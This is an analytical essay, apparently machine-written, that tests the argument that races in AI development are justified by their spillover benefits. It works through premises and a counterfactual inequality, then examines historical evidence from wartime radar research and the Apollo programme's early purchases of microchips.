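# Evaluating the Spillover Argument for Tolerating Races in AI Development

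## State the argument so that it can be tested

The spillover argument defends technological races. Its supporters grant that rival countries or companies waste money and take risks when they hurry to build something first. But they argue that the race also leaves behind inventions, skills and equipment that continue to benefit everyone else, and that these side benefits justify letting the race continue. Writers have told the histories of the railways, the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and the internet this way. Some now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), which companies and governments are competing to develop.

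People who make this argument are often making a looser point about a related subject, usually financial bubbles, in which excitement pushes prices and investment above what the businesses' value justifies. So the first step is to work out what they are committed to.

### How its holders put it

On 3 October 2025 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told an audience in Turin that AI was in a good kind of bubble. Paoli (2025), in *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, reports that he called it "industrial", as opposed to financial. PPC Land's *Bezos compares AI investment surge to internet bubble at Italian Tech Week* (2025) gives his two precedents. Investors in the biotechnology start-ups of the 1990s "all lost money but we did get a couple of life-saving drugs". The companies that laid fibre-optic cable during the internet boom went bankrupt, but the cable stayed in the ground for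 others to use. The Hill quotes him as saying that, in the end, "society benefits from those inventions".

In its strongest form, this argument says that the losses fall on people who chose to take the risk and end with the crash, while the gains reach everybody and last. But Bezos was responding to a worry about investors' money. Applying his remark to a race that might injure bystanders goes beyond what he was discussing.

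Ben Thompson's *The Benefits of Bubbles* (Stratechery, 2025) explains how the gains arise. Thompson does not dispute that there is a bubble (OpenAI had by then signed deals worth $1.4 trillion on reported revenue of $13 billion). He borrows the economist Carlota Perez's idea that speculative manias fund physical capacity that cautious investors would not. The crash ruins the builders, and later businesses get the infrastructure cheaply. He adds "cognitive capacity", the inventions and skills that appear when many people work on connected problems at once.

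Thompson's best example comes from a race in the strict sense. In the late 1990s Microsoft saw Netscape, a rival maker of web browsers, as a threat to its whole business. In 1999, as part of its effort to beat Netscape, it gave its own browser a function called XMLHttpRequest, which lets a web page fetch new data without reloading. People could then do real work inside a browser on any computer, which gradually weakened the advantage of Microsoft's own Windows system. Microsoft paid for the invention, but much of the benefit went to others, including its competitors. Thompson also asks what is lost when there is no bubble. Meta's virtual-reality division had taken in $10.8 billion against costs of $83.2 billion since late 2020, and he wonders how much more many start-ups would have invented.

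The investors Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber make the most ambitious version of the argument in *Boom* (2024). They find the same dynamics in the Manhattan Project (the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War), the Apollo programme (which put astronauts on the Moon), Bitcoin, and the long improvement of computer chips. They start from economic stagnation. Hobart says in City Journal's *Bubbles and Innovation* (2024) that productivity growth has roughly halved since about 1970, and he and Huber blame an aversion to risk, which they think bubbles can overcome.

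Their mechanism has two parts, linked investments and parallel work. To illustrate the first, Hobart imagines in Lux Capital's *Why financial booms and busts are the key to our progress* that an engineer in 1955 sketches a craft that could take off from the Moon and somebody else sketches a spacesuit. Neither has a market unless the other gets built, along with the rocket, the guidance system and the rest. Because President Kennedy set a deadline, every maker knew that all the others would be building too. The atomic bomb is an example of the second part. Its engineers did not know which method of enriching uranium would succeed, so they built plants for several at once. Hobart argues in the City Journal interview that if they had tried the methods one after another, they might have picked the wrong one and run out of money and enthusiasm. He says of such projects in general that "it will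 either get done then or probably not get done at all".

That last remark is a stronger claim than anything in Bezos or Thompson. If Hobart is right, the benefits of a boom might never have arrived without it, rather than just arriving later.

The idea has an academic history. *Bubbles in Society* (2008) treated Apollo as a bubble that lowered a whole society's aversion to risk. Gisler, Sornette and Woodard (2010), in *Exuberant innovation*, found the same pattern in the Human Genome Project, where a public programme raced private ones to sequence human DNA, and suggested that governments could use such bubbles deliberately. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, makes the best economic case for the idea. On his reading of the literature, company research earns the company 10 to 15 per cent a year and the economy well over 40 per cent, because other firms build on the results. Companies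 consider only their own return, so they do far too little research. A mania increases investment in a new technology, and spending that looks excessive when judged by a company's own return may be closer to the right amount for society.

### Race, spillover, externality, counterfactual

The discussion below relies on four terms, which can be illustrated with an example from a single street. A race is development in which the wish to finish before a rival drives each party's effort or speed. Two cafés fitting out premises opposite each other are racing if each pays its builders overtime to open before the other. If they open in the same month without caring about each other, they are not racing, however fast the builders work.

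A spillover is a benefit that reaches people other than those who paid for or carried out the work. For example, when a property owner relays the broken pavement outside, everyone who walks down the street gets a dry path. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in it. The dry path is an externality, and so is the noise if the builders drill at night and keep the neighbours awake. People who defend races tend to talk about the spillovers rather than the costs to others.

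Now suppose the council had already booked a crew to re-lay the same pavement in the spring. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the race, including the same benefit arriving later or by another route. In this case, the street would have had a good pavement from spring onwards anyway. The race's contribution is therefore one winter of good pavement, rather than the twenty years the paving will last.

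### Four kinds of contest

People who make the spillover argument draw their evidence from wars, competition between states or between firms, and investment booms, often on the same page. These cases differ in who pays and in what happens to the loser.

In a war, the government pays and hurries because it fears defeat, so almost any expense looks reasonable. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (Windows on Theory, 2023) attributes the bomb's enormous cost mainly to haste, because managers saved time whenever they had to choose between saving time and saving money. Countries that started later built the bomb for far less. In a peacetime contest between states, such as the one behind Apollo, taxpayers still pay, but the loser survives and either side can stop. When firms compete, shareholders provide the money and the loser forfeits a market. An investment boom has thousands of backers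 and no defined finish, and several companies can end up rich.

An investment boom can happen without a race, although fear of rivals can fuel a boom. Paoli reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he would rather "misspend a couple hundred billion dollars" than be late to superintelligence. In What's Your Problem?'s *How Bubbles Power Breakthroughs* (2025), Hobart recalls Microsoft's chief executive telling investors that underspending on AI looked riskier than overspending, and adds that competitors listen to investor calls. AI development is at once an investment boom, a contest between firms and a contest between states, so it is easy to apply a precedent for one of these to another.

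Reviewers of *Boom* have complained about this. *It's So Over, We're So Back*, a review in American Affairs, objects that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were planned government projects with specific goals, unlike the decentralised enthusiasm behind Bitcoin, and that the word "bubble" loses its power if everything is one. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor found the book's claim "somewhat true", partly because the book redefines "bubble" in ways that help make the claim true.

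Hobart and Huber can fairly reply that the label matters less than the shared mechanism, in which many linked efforts start at once. But in the Apollo story, a deadline and a budget coordinated those efforts. Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains why Congress paid, but it doesn't settle whether anything else could have persuaded Congress or another funder to pay for a similar burst of work. A defender of races therefore has to show that the rivalry mattered, not just that the burst of work did.

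### Five premises

The historical record supports tolerating a race to build advanced AI only if all of the following are true.

1. The benefits were real.
2. The race caused them.
3. No cheaper route would have given them.
4. They exceeded the harms.
5. AI is alike in the respects that matter.

The argument claims that the benefits were real. Nobody seriously doubts this for fibre or nuclear power, but the size of the benefits is harder to establish. Bezos's "couple" of drugs came from an industry whose public companies had net losses of more than $40 billion, according to a 2004 *Wall Street Journal* count that Paoli cites. Whether the drugs were worth those losses depends on which drugs they were and how many patients they helped. Timing also makes the benefits hard to assess, since Gisler and colleagues expected the results of the Human Genome Project to take decades to exploit.

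Arena Magazine's review *Bubbling Up* presents the defenders' case on causation by asking whether the United States would have sent a man to the Moon without the Cold War, or mustered the resources for the bomb without the fear that Nazi Germany would build one first. Probably neither would have happened when it did. That answers the question for the Moon landing itself but leaves open whether the side benefits needed a race, because a society can want better computer chips without wanting to go to the Moon.

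The premise about better routes is easy to confuse with the one about causation. Causation concerns what would have happened if nobody had raced and nobody had done anything special instead, while the premise about routes concerns what people could have chosen to do instead. On the café street, the council's spring booking bears on causation, and whether residents could have petitioned for an earlier date bears on routes. Morck gives defenders their best support on routes by arguing that stronger patents can slow innovation and that officials who subsidise research are poor at picking winners. The transistor, the switch in every modern chip, counts against him. As Hobart himself tells McKenzie in *Boom, busts, and long term progress with Byrne Hobart*, AT&T, a telephone company with a legal monopoly, developed the transistor in its own laboratory and then licensed it cheaply to other organisations.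 It would be hard to name a larger spillover, and it came from a firm with no rival in its main business.

Morck calls economic comparisons of the social gains and losses from manias "remarkably rare". He cites a model by the economist Kevin Lansing in which a technology bubble with a costly crash still benefits society on balance if the technology's return to society is more than 2.5 times its return to the innovator. Company research appears to meet that condition. But the model counts only financial harms, not injuries the technology itself might cause, and the atomic bomb shows how large that omission can be. In the What's Your Problem? interview, Hobart says he suspects that the bomb has saved lives on balance, because it led to nuclear power, which displaced coal. Asked in effect whether he would make that trade on purpose, he says he would have to give it a lot of thought.

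The argument also depends on how closely AI resembles earlier bubbles. In *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, the economic historian DeLong (2025) counts twelve dimensions to the AI boom and finds six at least somewhat familiar from earlier bubbles and six "wild and new". That partial resemblance may be enough to support the argument, or it may be no help, depending on which dimensions produce the benefits and which produce the dangers. Hobart told City Journal that he is "not a huge believer" in existential risks from AI (risks to humanity's survival), though he tries to take them seriously. A reader who thinks those risks are substantial can accept all of his history and still reject the conclusion.

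Writing in American Affairs, Hobart and Huber distinguish good bubbles from bad ones largely in hindsight, and they concede that the productive ones look trivial or crazy at the time. This is a further difficulty for the spillover argument, because anyone deciding whether to tolerate a race has to decide before its results are known. A list of past successes overstates the odds of success unless it also includes the races and booms that left little behind.

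### The test as an inequality

The premises about benefits, causes, routes and harms combine into one comparison. Write B for benefits, C for costs and H for harms, each added up over everyone affected, racers and bystanders alike. Tolerating a race pays only if

B(race) − B(alternative) > [C(race) − C(alternative)] + [H(race) − H(alternative)]

where "alternative" means the best course that people could really have taken instead. In words, the race's extra benefits over that alternative must exceed its extra costs and harms over the same alternative.

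Suppose the new pavement is worth $200,000 to the café street over its life. The council would have laid the same pavement in the spring at the same price, so nearly all of that sum appears under both B(race) and B(alternative) and cancels. Suppose also that keeping feet dry over the winter and getting coffee a few weeks earlier are together worth $10,000. If the overtime cost $6,000 and the neighbours valued their lost sleep at $7,000, the race left the street $3,000 worse off than the alternative. Someone who compared the whole $200,000 with the same $13,000 would have wrongly credited the race with a net gain of $187,000.

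The alternative must be the best one available. Using an ideal research ministry that no country has ever had would be unfair to the defenders, and using inaction would be unfair to the critics, since almost anything looks good beside doing nothing. The usual accounting overstates C when a boom ends in a stock-market crash. Hobart and Huber note that almost $6 trillion disappeared after the internet bubble burst, but much of that was paper wealth, and some investors' losses were gains for others who sold early. Society's loss is the labour and materials that went into things nobody wanted, plus the damage if the crash spreads to banks and jobs.

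### The security argument

Many people instead defend a race with the security argument, that a rival must not win. The benefit they expect depends on who wins, whereas a spillover comes from the work done during the race and can arrive whoever wins. Either argument could therefore be sound even if the other fails. Both appear in the What's Your Problem? interview, where the host justifies the Manhattan Project's gambles by the prospect of a Nazi bomb and Hobart brings up nuclear power a few minutes later.

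The atomic bomb is an example. American work on it began out of fear that Germany was determined to build one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, German scientists explored the question, but their government never committed the people and money that a real programme needed. The original security reason therefore rested on a mistaken, though understandable, belief, but that doesn't change the value of the electricity that nuclear power stations have since produced. Conversely, a country might have excellent reasons to stay ahead of an enemy in some weapon and get no other benefit from the work.

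The two arguments can conflict, because spillovers depend on knowledge spreading, which makes a lead harder to keep. Thompson is encouraged that AI innovations do not stay secret for long and that the best models often hold their lead for weeks rather than years. But those same facts weaken any case for racing that depends on staying ahead. Some staff at AI companies make that case. *Boom*, in a passage that Bayesian Investor quotes, describes people at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere who feel a responsibility to make AI happen first "so they can make it happen right". They may be correct, but theirs is a security argument with companies in the place of countries, and it needs its own evidence about the rival and what the rival would do if it won.

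### Which case tests which premise

Apollo is the best test of whether the benefits were real and how large they were, because its admirers have given figures that others can check. The Manhattan Project tests how the benefits compare with the harms, since the same research led to power stations and to the destruction of two cities. Dot-com fibre is the natural test of whether the precedents resemble AI, because Bezos and Thompson both cite it when they talk about AI. Testing the premise about cheaper routes requires comparing several ways of paying for research, including the military procurement that the economist Vernon Ruttan credited with many of the twentieth century's major technologies. Radar is the most useful case for testing causation, because several countries were developing it separately before the Second World War began.

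## Ask what would have come without the race: radar

Radar finds distant objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. It helped the Allies win the Second World War and has guided airliners ever since, so it regularly appears in lists of the war's benefits to civilians. How much of that benefit came from the war depends on how radar would have developed if nobody had been racing an enemy to build it.

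### Radio echoes before the war

American work on radar grew out of an accident in 1930. Lawrence Hyland, an engineer at the US Naval Research Laboratory, was measuring the strength of radio navigation beams when his meter reading began to jump. According to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*, he checked for loose connections before he realised that aeroplanes using a nearby airfield were reflecting part of the beam down to him.

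Engineers in several other countries were also secretly developing radio detection. The US Navy and Army ran separate programmes on different wavelengths, as Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory* describes, and the United States fell behind Britain and Germany. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) attributes this partly to a lack of central direction. Still, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) notes that scientists understood most of the basic physics before the war began.

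Engineers lacked a strong source of microwaves, which are radio waves only centimetres long. A small aerial can focus such short waves into a narrow beam, so a microwave radar set could fit inside an aircraft and still detect a surfaced submarine. In 1940 Alfred Loomis, a wealthy American with a private laboratory, led a committee that looked for a suitable source. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that the committee found none with enough power.

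Armed forces paid for much of this early work because they feared air attack. Some military rivalry would therefore have existed even without the Second World War, and anyone building a counterfactual has to decide whether to remove the war or the rivalry. It is more realistic to remove the war and keep the ordinary military worries of the 1930s.

### The magnetron and the Radiation Laboratory

British physicists already had what Loomis was looking for. In early 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot at the University of Birmingham built a cavity magnetron, a copper block with hollow chambers in which a stream of electrons produces powerful microwaves. That September, a British mission led by Sir Henry Tizard took blueprints and prototypes to the United States to exchange for American technology. James Baxter, a historian of the wartime research effort, called the magnetron "the most valuable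 cargo ever brought to our shores".

The Americans had just set up an organisation that could use it. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved a committee of civilian scientists, which a year later became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). OSRD contracted its research out to universities and companies. Its largest contractor was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which received $106.8 million, 23 per cent of OSRD's research spending. Gross and Sampat calculate that 94 per cent of that money went to radar, at a new centre that was given a deliberately misleading name, the Radiation Laboratory.

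About twenty scientists started work there in November 1940, months before anyone had finalised the contract. By December they had a crude radar set on an MIT roof. At its peak in 1945 the laboratory had at least 3,500 staff and was spending close to $4 million a month. Its engineers developed more than 100 radar systems, including sets for hunting submarines, aiming guns and landing aircraft in fog, and manufacturers produced $1.5 billion worth of equipment from their designs. The laboratory closed on the last day of 1945, and most of the staff went back to universities.

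In 1946 MIT published a history of the laboratory that credited it with advancing its field by 25 years in five. Taken literally, that means the war brought microwave radar forward by about twenty years. But MIT was judging its own work, and nobody had a way to measure the speedup, so twenty years is better used as a generous upper limit.

### Three civilian descendants

Civilian uses of radar had very different starting points, so the war didn't bring them all forward by the same amount.

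Airlines were working on landing and traffic control well before they had radar. The American pilot James Doolittle took off, flew and landed by instruments alone in 1929. By the late 1930s some airports had radio beams to guide pilots towards the runway, and controllers in the United States were tracking airliners by radio reports and markers on a map. The Radiation Laboratory added ground-controlled approach, in which an operator watches the aircraft on a radar screen and talks the pilot down. American civil controllers tried out a radar-equipped tower in 1946 and were using radar routinely for arrivals and departures by 1952. Somebody would probably have paid for this without a war, because air travel was already growing fast. US airlines were carrying more than a million passengers a year by 1938, over twenty times as many as a decade earlier, according to figures cited in *World War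 II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2018). The war plausibly brought radar into civil air traffic control years sooner, but is unlikely to have done so by decades.

Microwave links carry telephone calls and television pictures between towers. Engineers sent messages across the English Channel this way in 1931, and AT&T opened a link between New York and Boston in 1947 and one across the continent in 1951. Wartime work supplied better components and many engineers who knew how to use them. But telephone companies were already testing coaxial cable for the same job in the 1930s. If microwave links had come later, customers would have lost only the difference in cost and quality between the two technologies.

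Radio astronomy is the strongest case for crediting the war with a spillover. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky, investigating static on transatlantic telephone calls, picked up radio waves from the Milky Way. Almost nobody followed this up except Grote Reber, an engineer who built a dish in his yard in 1937. In 1942 James Hey, investigating apparent German jamming of British radar, traced the interference to the Sun. After the war, physicists such as Bernard Lovell in Manchester started observing with surplus army radar sets. Radio astronomy had no paying customers, so without the free equipment and trained people it might have stayed a hobby for much longer.

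### From dates to a counterfactual

The same procedure works for other races. Start with a narrow benefit, such as radar landings at civil airports, because "radar" as a whole is too broad to date. List what existed before the race and what was still missing. Then ask who else was working on the missing part or would have paid for it, and estimate a range of dates by which they would have succeeded. If the benefit is worth v a year, then

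race's contribution = v × (date without the race − date with it) − value of whatever the race delayed

Suppose radar landings began in 1947, would have begun in 1955 without the race, and were worth $50 million a year to passengers and airlines. The race gets credit for eight years of that benefit, or $400 million, no matter how long airports keep using radar.

The subtraction at the end is easy to forget. Commercial television launched in the United States at the 1939 New York World's Fair, but Field recounts that the government banned the production of sets from April 1942 to August 1945. If viewers lost three years of television worth $60 million a year, the $400 million falls to $220 million.

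If such projects happen now or never, as Hobart holds, then this one would not have happened later without the race, and the race gets credit for the whole benefit. Independent invention is the best evidence against this. Soviet engineers also built magnetrons with several cavities in the late 1930s and published the design in 1940, so more than one team could evidently build the device that made the Radiation Laboratory possible.

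The formula also assumes that an early start only makes a benefit arrive sooner. An early start could do more than that if early work attracts other researchers, who attract still more.

### Did wartime research produce more invention?

Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, looked for this kind of lasting effect. They collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, worth over $9 billion in today's money, and matched the patents that came out of them to the full US patent record. They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county. For each cluster they worked out the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded, and then followed its patenting from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form, their equation is

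ln(patents in year t) = βₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect accounts for some places always patenting more than others, and the year effect accounts for national ups and downs. βₜ then measures how far clusters with more OSRD money had pulled ahead by year t. It was roughly flat until 1940, which suggests that officials had not simply picked places that were already pulling ahead. It jumped during the war, dipped when the contracts ended, and then climbed for decades. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding.

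Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard, is the most dramatic example. In their introduction, Gross and Sampat report that electronics patenting there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell almost to its old level, and by 1960 was ten times higher than before the war. In their detailed discussion, they instead attribute the thirtyfold rise to communications patenting and describe electronics as following a similar but weaker path. The pattern of a wartime rise, a fall and later growth is therefore more reliable than the exact multiples.

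The programme lasted five years, but its effects were still growing 25 years later. Gross and Sampat first checked whether people were building directly on OSRD's inventions, but the growth came from patents that did not cite them. Nor did it come mainly from companies that had produced OSRD patents. Cold War military spending could also have explained the growth, since it often went to the same places, but the effect was about as large in clusters that received little of it.

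The remaining explanation was local clustering, in which a company gains from being near others in its field because it can hire from the same pool of engineers, buy from the same suppliers and pick up ideas. The patent records fit this explanation. Local companies moved in from other fields, companies elsewhere shifted research to the funded clusters, and new companies started up. Inventors also cited their neighbours' patents more often. But Gross and Sampat could not track individual engineers between jobs, so they inferred clustering partly by ruling out the alternatives.

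The gains from these contracts were entirely in the 5 per cent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. According to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, the research effort "did not create these technology clusters per se". It speeded up innovation in places that already had inventors, companies and universities.

The extra patents also may not all be a benefit to society, because some invention may only have moved from one place to another. If two counties each produce 100 patents a year and an inventor's firm moves between them, one county might then produce 120 and the other 80. The first would produce 50 per cent more than the second, but the country would have gained nothing. Something like this may have happened, because clusters with little OSRD money patented less after the war. Gross and Sampat suggest that some invention migrated to the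 heavily funded clusters, and they acknowledge that their method measures the widening gap between places rather than the effect on each place alone.

Their comparison with Britain and France avoids the problem of movement within the United States. In the fields that OSRD had funded most heavily, American patenting had grown over 50 per cent more than foreign patenting by 1970. But the comparison deliberately removes any general difference in growth between the countries, so it measures a change in the mix of fields. Americans moved towards electronics and communications. It is still unclear whether they invented more in total, although a move into fields with large spillovers could be valuable even if the total stayed the same.

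### What happened in the factories

Field studied wartime production instead of research, and found that the war's effects were much less favourable. He measures total factor productivity (TFP), the ratio of output to the combined inputs of labour and capital. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), he reports that TFP in US manufacturing fell by 1.40 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941. He chose 1941 and 1948 because both were close to peacetime conditions. Only about 5 per cent of America's real defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war came before December 1941.

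The calculation subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output:

TFP growth = output growth − (0.3 × capital growth) − (0.7 × labour growth)

In his 2018 paper, Field put annual growth in manufacturing at 1.98 per cent for output, 3.90 for capital and 1.94 for labour, which implies that TFP fell by 0.55 per cent a year. He later included government-owned factories and machines, which raised capital growth to 6.75 per cent. With the same output and labour figures, TFP fell by 1.40 per cent a year. Much of this government plant was of little use in peacetime, so part of the decline reflects investment in the wrong things rather than a loss of skill. But manufacturing TFP fell even with government plant excluded.

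This is surprising because wartime workers did learn. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) used newly digitised records to show that aircraft plants became more productive as orders surged, especially plants already near capacity. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), Field finds such gains clearly in the figures for 1942 to 1943, but they were too small to offset the previous year's fall in productivity, when factories switched products and ran short of materials.

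He explains the puzzle with two bombers. A factory makes B-24s, and each costs less than the one before. It then retools to make the larger B-29, which costs much more at first but also gets cheaper with practice. An observer who visits at almost any time will see productivity rising, yet it may be no higher at the end than at the beginning. Whether it is higher depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth, which is hard to judge because bombers have no ordinary buyers.

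Most of the wartime products also disappeared after the war. Eighteen American shipyards had built 2,710 Liberty ships, a simple type of cargo vessel, and no shipbuilder has since needed to build so many ships of one design. Transport equipment other than cars, including ships and aircraft, rose from 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 per cent in 1944, then fell to 2.7 per cent by 1948. Carmakers made no civilian cars for more than three years during the war.

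The economist Robert Gordon disagrees. He argues that the shipyards' lessons applied to manufacturing in general, and companies used them to meet enormous postwar demand. "People do not forget," he writes, in a passage quoted in Xconomy's *How a War on Climate Change Could Restore Economic Growth in America* (2016). By his figures, TFP in the whole economy grew about 3.4 per cent a year in the 1940s, nearly twice the rate of the 1930s.

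Field mainly objects to the starting date. In 1940 unemployment was still close to 15 per cent, and measured productivity is usually low in a slump, so measuring from that year attributes an ordinary recovery to the war. Field calculates that TFP grew by at most 2.63 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, compared with 2.80 per cent between 1929 and 1941. He is right about the dates, and correcting them removes most of Gordon's wartime leap. But productivity did rise outside manufacturing, in shops, railways and utilities, which supports part of Gordon's case. Field wrote in 2025 that Gordon was still sceptical.

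Field assumes that without the war, manufacturing would have kept up its strong progress of the 1930s. That may be too optimistic. In his 2018 figures, TFP growth was already slowing, from 5.12 per cent a year in the 1920s to 3.25 per cent in the 1930s, and it was only 1.49 per cent between 1949 and 1973. But TFP was lower in 1948 than in 1941, so the war compares badly even with a counterfactual in which manufacturing made no progress in those seven years.

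### How both findings can be true

Gross and Sampat studied research, while Field studied mass production, which was vastly larger. OSRD spent about $536 million in the dollars of the time, while the government spent $45 billion on aircraft alone. Even very successful research would hardly have shown up in manufacturing statistics by 1948, and in Middlesex County the post-war rise in patenting had barely begun by then. "People do not forget" applies well to knowledge of how magnetrons work, but less well to knowledge of the best order in which to assemble a ship that is no longer in demand.

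There may also have been a benefit that neither measured well. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, agrees that few wartime production methods were useful later, but suggests that success made engineers more confident and managers more willing to pay for research. His example is his father, a rubber chemist, who averaged 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 afterwards. Rockoff found nothing in the later patents that came specifically from the war, and he thinks the growth of his father's company was probably the main reason for the increase. Field replies that confidence is hard to evaluate, and that too much of it may have helped lead American governments into the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam.

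A defender of races cannot count the wartime research and ignore the wartime production. If the race means the whole mobilisation, its effects include both the better radar and the lost years of civilian progress. If it means only the research programme, the balance looks much better, but the defender then has to explain why a country would need a war to run one.

### War and rivalry are different causes

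Fear of Germany made Roosevelt willing to pay for radar and thousands of scientists willing to drop their own work, so the race deserves credit for the urgency. But the work itself advanced through cooperation. Britain gave the United States its best device. The Radiation Laboratory hosted a British liaison officer and ran a branch in Britain. Manufacturers sent engineers to work alongside the researchers, and the American radar laboratories and armed services met every month to share inventions and settle who would patent what. Military secrecy did limit how far the knowledge could spread beyond them. Officials rejected a proposal to divide the Radiation Laboratory's work among several universities because they thought this would be less efficient.

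Germany had more rivalry between its own research groups, which seems to have hurt its radar work. According to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War*, too many German agencies were competing and they communicated poorly, while British radar benefited from central direction and funding. Radar is therefore a poor precedent for defending competition between laboratories or companies, though a few national histories are not enough to prove that coordination always works better.

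Gross and Sampat (2022) are careful about applying the wartime model elsewhere. They argue that it suits crises, including pandemics, in which a disease creates the urgency without a human rival. Conditions in 1940 were also unusual because the military was the main customer and could say what it needed, and researchers already had much of the science. James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, thought that the time for basic research was before a crisis. OSRD mostly turned existing knowledge into equipment, and according to the publisher's summary of Field's *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), the war temporarily shut down basic research. A race run this way uses up old discoveries faster than it makes new ones, so holding such races too often could leave later ones with less to build on.

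### Crediting a race with whatever followed it

The most common mistake in these histories is to treat everything that came after a race as its result. Xconomy's article, for instance, includes radar among technologies that without the war "would otherwise have taken decades to arrive". Yet several countries had working radar before the war, and the US Navy was fitting production sets to its ships before the United States entered it. The claim is more plausible for microwave radar, so it matters which kind a writer means.

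An account that makes this mistake often begins on the day the money arrived, so it omits Hyland and his jumping meter. It mentions the winning team but not the others who were close behind. It credits the race with an invention's full value for as long as people use it, instead of the value of the years saved. Its statistics, if any, may start in a slump year. And it rarely mentions what people stopped doing in order to race, because a delay such as a family buying a television set in 1946 instead of 1942 leaves no obvious trace in the history of technology.

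## Measure the side benefits: the Apollo programme

A defender of the spillover argument who can show that a race made a benefit arrive sooner still has to show how much the benefit was worth. Economists have recently used half a century of factory records to test the claimed benefits of the Apollo programme.

The space race began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States set up the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) the following year, and in May 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, by then 4.4 per cent of federal spending. At its peak, the agency received over 0.7 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and employed more than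 400,000 people, about nine in ten of them through private contractors. NASA's first head, Keith Glennan, favoured contracting, partly because he thought it would strengthen the aerospace industry and the wider economy.

People who claim that the Apollo programme was worth its cost to society usually list the products that came out of it, point to the market it provided for the first microchips, or estimate its return for the economy as a whole.

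### Spin-off lists and the missing baseline

Some of the most familiar inventions credited to the space programme came from elsewhere. A DuPont chemist discovered Teflon in 1938, a Swiss engineer patented Velcro in the 1950s, and General Foods developed the powdered drink Tang in 1957, the year before NASA was founded. The space programme used all three and made them more famous.

Experts' lists of spillovers also need checking. *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier* (Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo, 2025) gives solar cells and memory foam as examples of space innovations that found uses elsewhere. But Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Satellites then gave solar cells an early market, so the space programme, like radar's wartime developers, deserves credit for some years of faster improvement but not for the invention. NASA did pay for the research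 behind memory foam, but its aim was to improve aircraft seats, which it could have pursued without a race to the Moon.

These lists lack a baseline, an estimate of what the same people and money would have produced otherwise. NASA's contractors employed 376,700 people in 1965. Without the Moon programme, most of them would have been working on something else, and some would have invented things. A list with no baseline leaves out earlier work and other developers, as the careless histories of radar do, and doesn't compare the successes with the cost of the whole programme.

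Kantor and Whalley cite more modest assessments from space scientists. Surveys of these scientists from shortly after the race suggest that NASA's contribution to most technologies was incremental, combining existing ones or speeding up their development. Whalley told Astronomy that there were "a lot of stories kind of running around", and that he and Kantor were trying to work out how big the effects were.

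### An early customer for microchips

The integrated circuit, or microchip, is a stronger example than anything on the lists. It puts several transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor devised the first versions in 1958 and 1959, for reasons unrelated to the Moon programme. Early chips were expensive and few customers trusted them. In 1962 the MIT engineers designing Apollo's guidance computer chose them anyway, because the computer had to be small and light. By 1963 Apollo was buying around 60 per cent of all the chips made in the United States. The average price of a chip fell from about $50 in 1962 to under $3 in 1968.

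A big early order can create a spillover because manufacturers learn by producing. Each doubling of total output to date tends to cut the cost by a roughly constant percentage, and the lower price then attracts commercial buyers. This allows a rough estimate of how much time Apollo saved. If one customer has bought a share s of everything made so far, then without that customer the industry would be behind by

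doublings lost = log₂(1 / (1 − s))

With s at 0.6, the industry would be 1.3 doublings behind, a delay of about sixteen months if total output was doubling every year. The estimate is too low if other customers bought chips only because Apollo had already made them cheaper and more reliable, which is probably partly true, since NASA's inspectors were unusually demanding. It is too high if other customers would have bought the chips that Apollo bought.

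The US Air Force was already becoming a very large customer for microchips. It chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile and soon bought more than NASA. Without the Moon race, this demand would have remained, and only the absence of the whole Cold War would have removed both. So the Moon race probably brought cheap chips forward by a year or two at most. But because almost every industry now uses chips, even one year of earlier progress could be worth a great deal.

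### Returns to the whole economy

In 1976 Michael Evans of Chase Econometrics, a forecasting firm, tried to estimate NASA's total effect on the economy. As Corrado and colleagues describe it, his study separated the short-term effects of NASA's demand from long-term gains in productivity. He estimated the return on NASA's research at 43 per cent a year. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, responded in 1977 that the study might overstate the benefits. Evans had inferred the link between NASA's research and national productivity from the way the two moved together over a fairly short run of years, when much else in the American economy was also changing. The auditors thought the result too fragile to support the study's conclusions.

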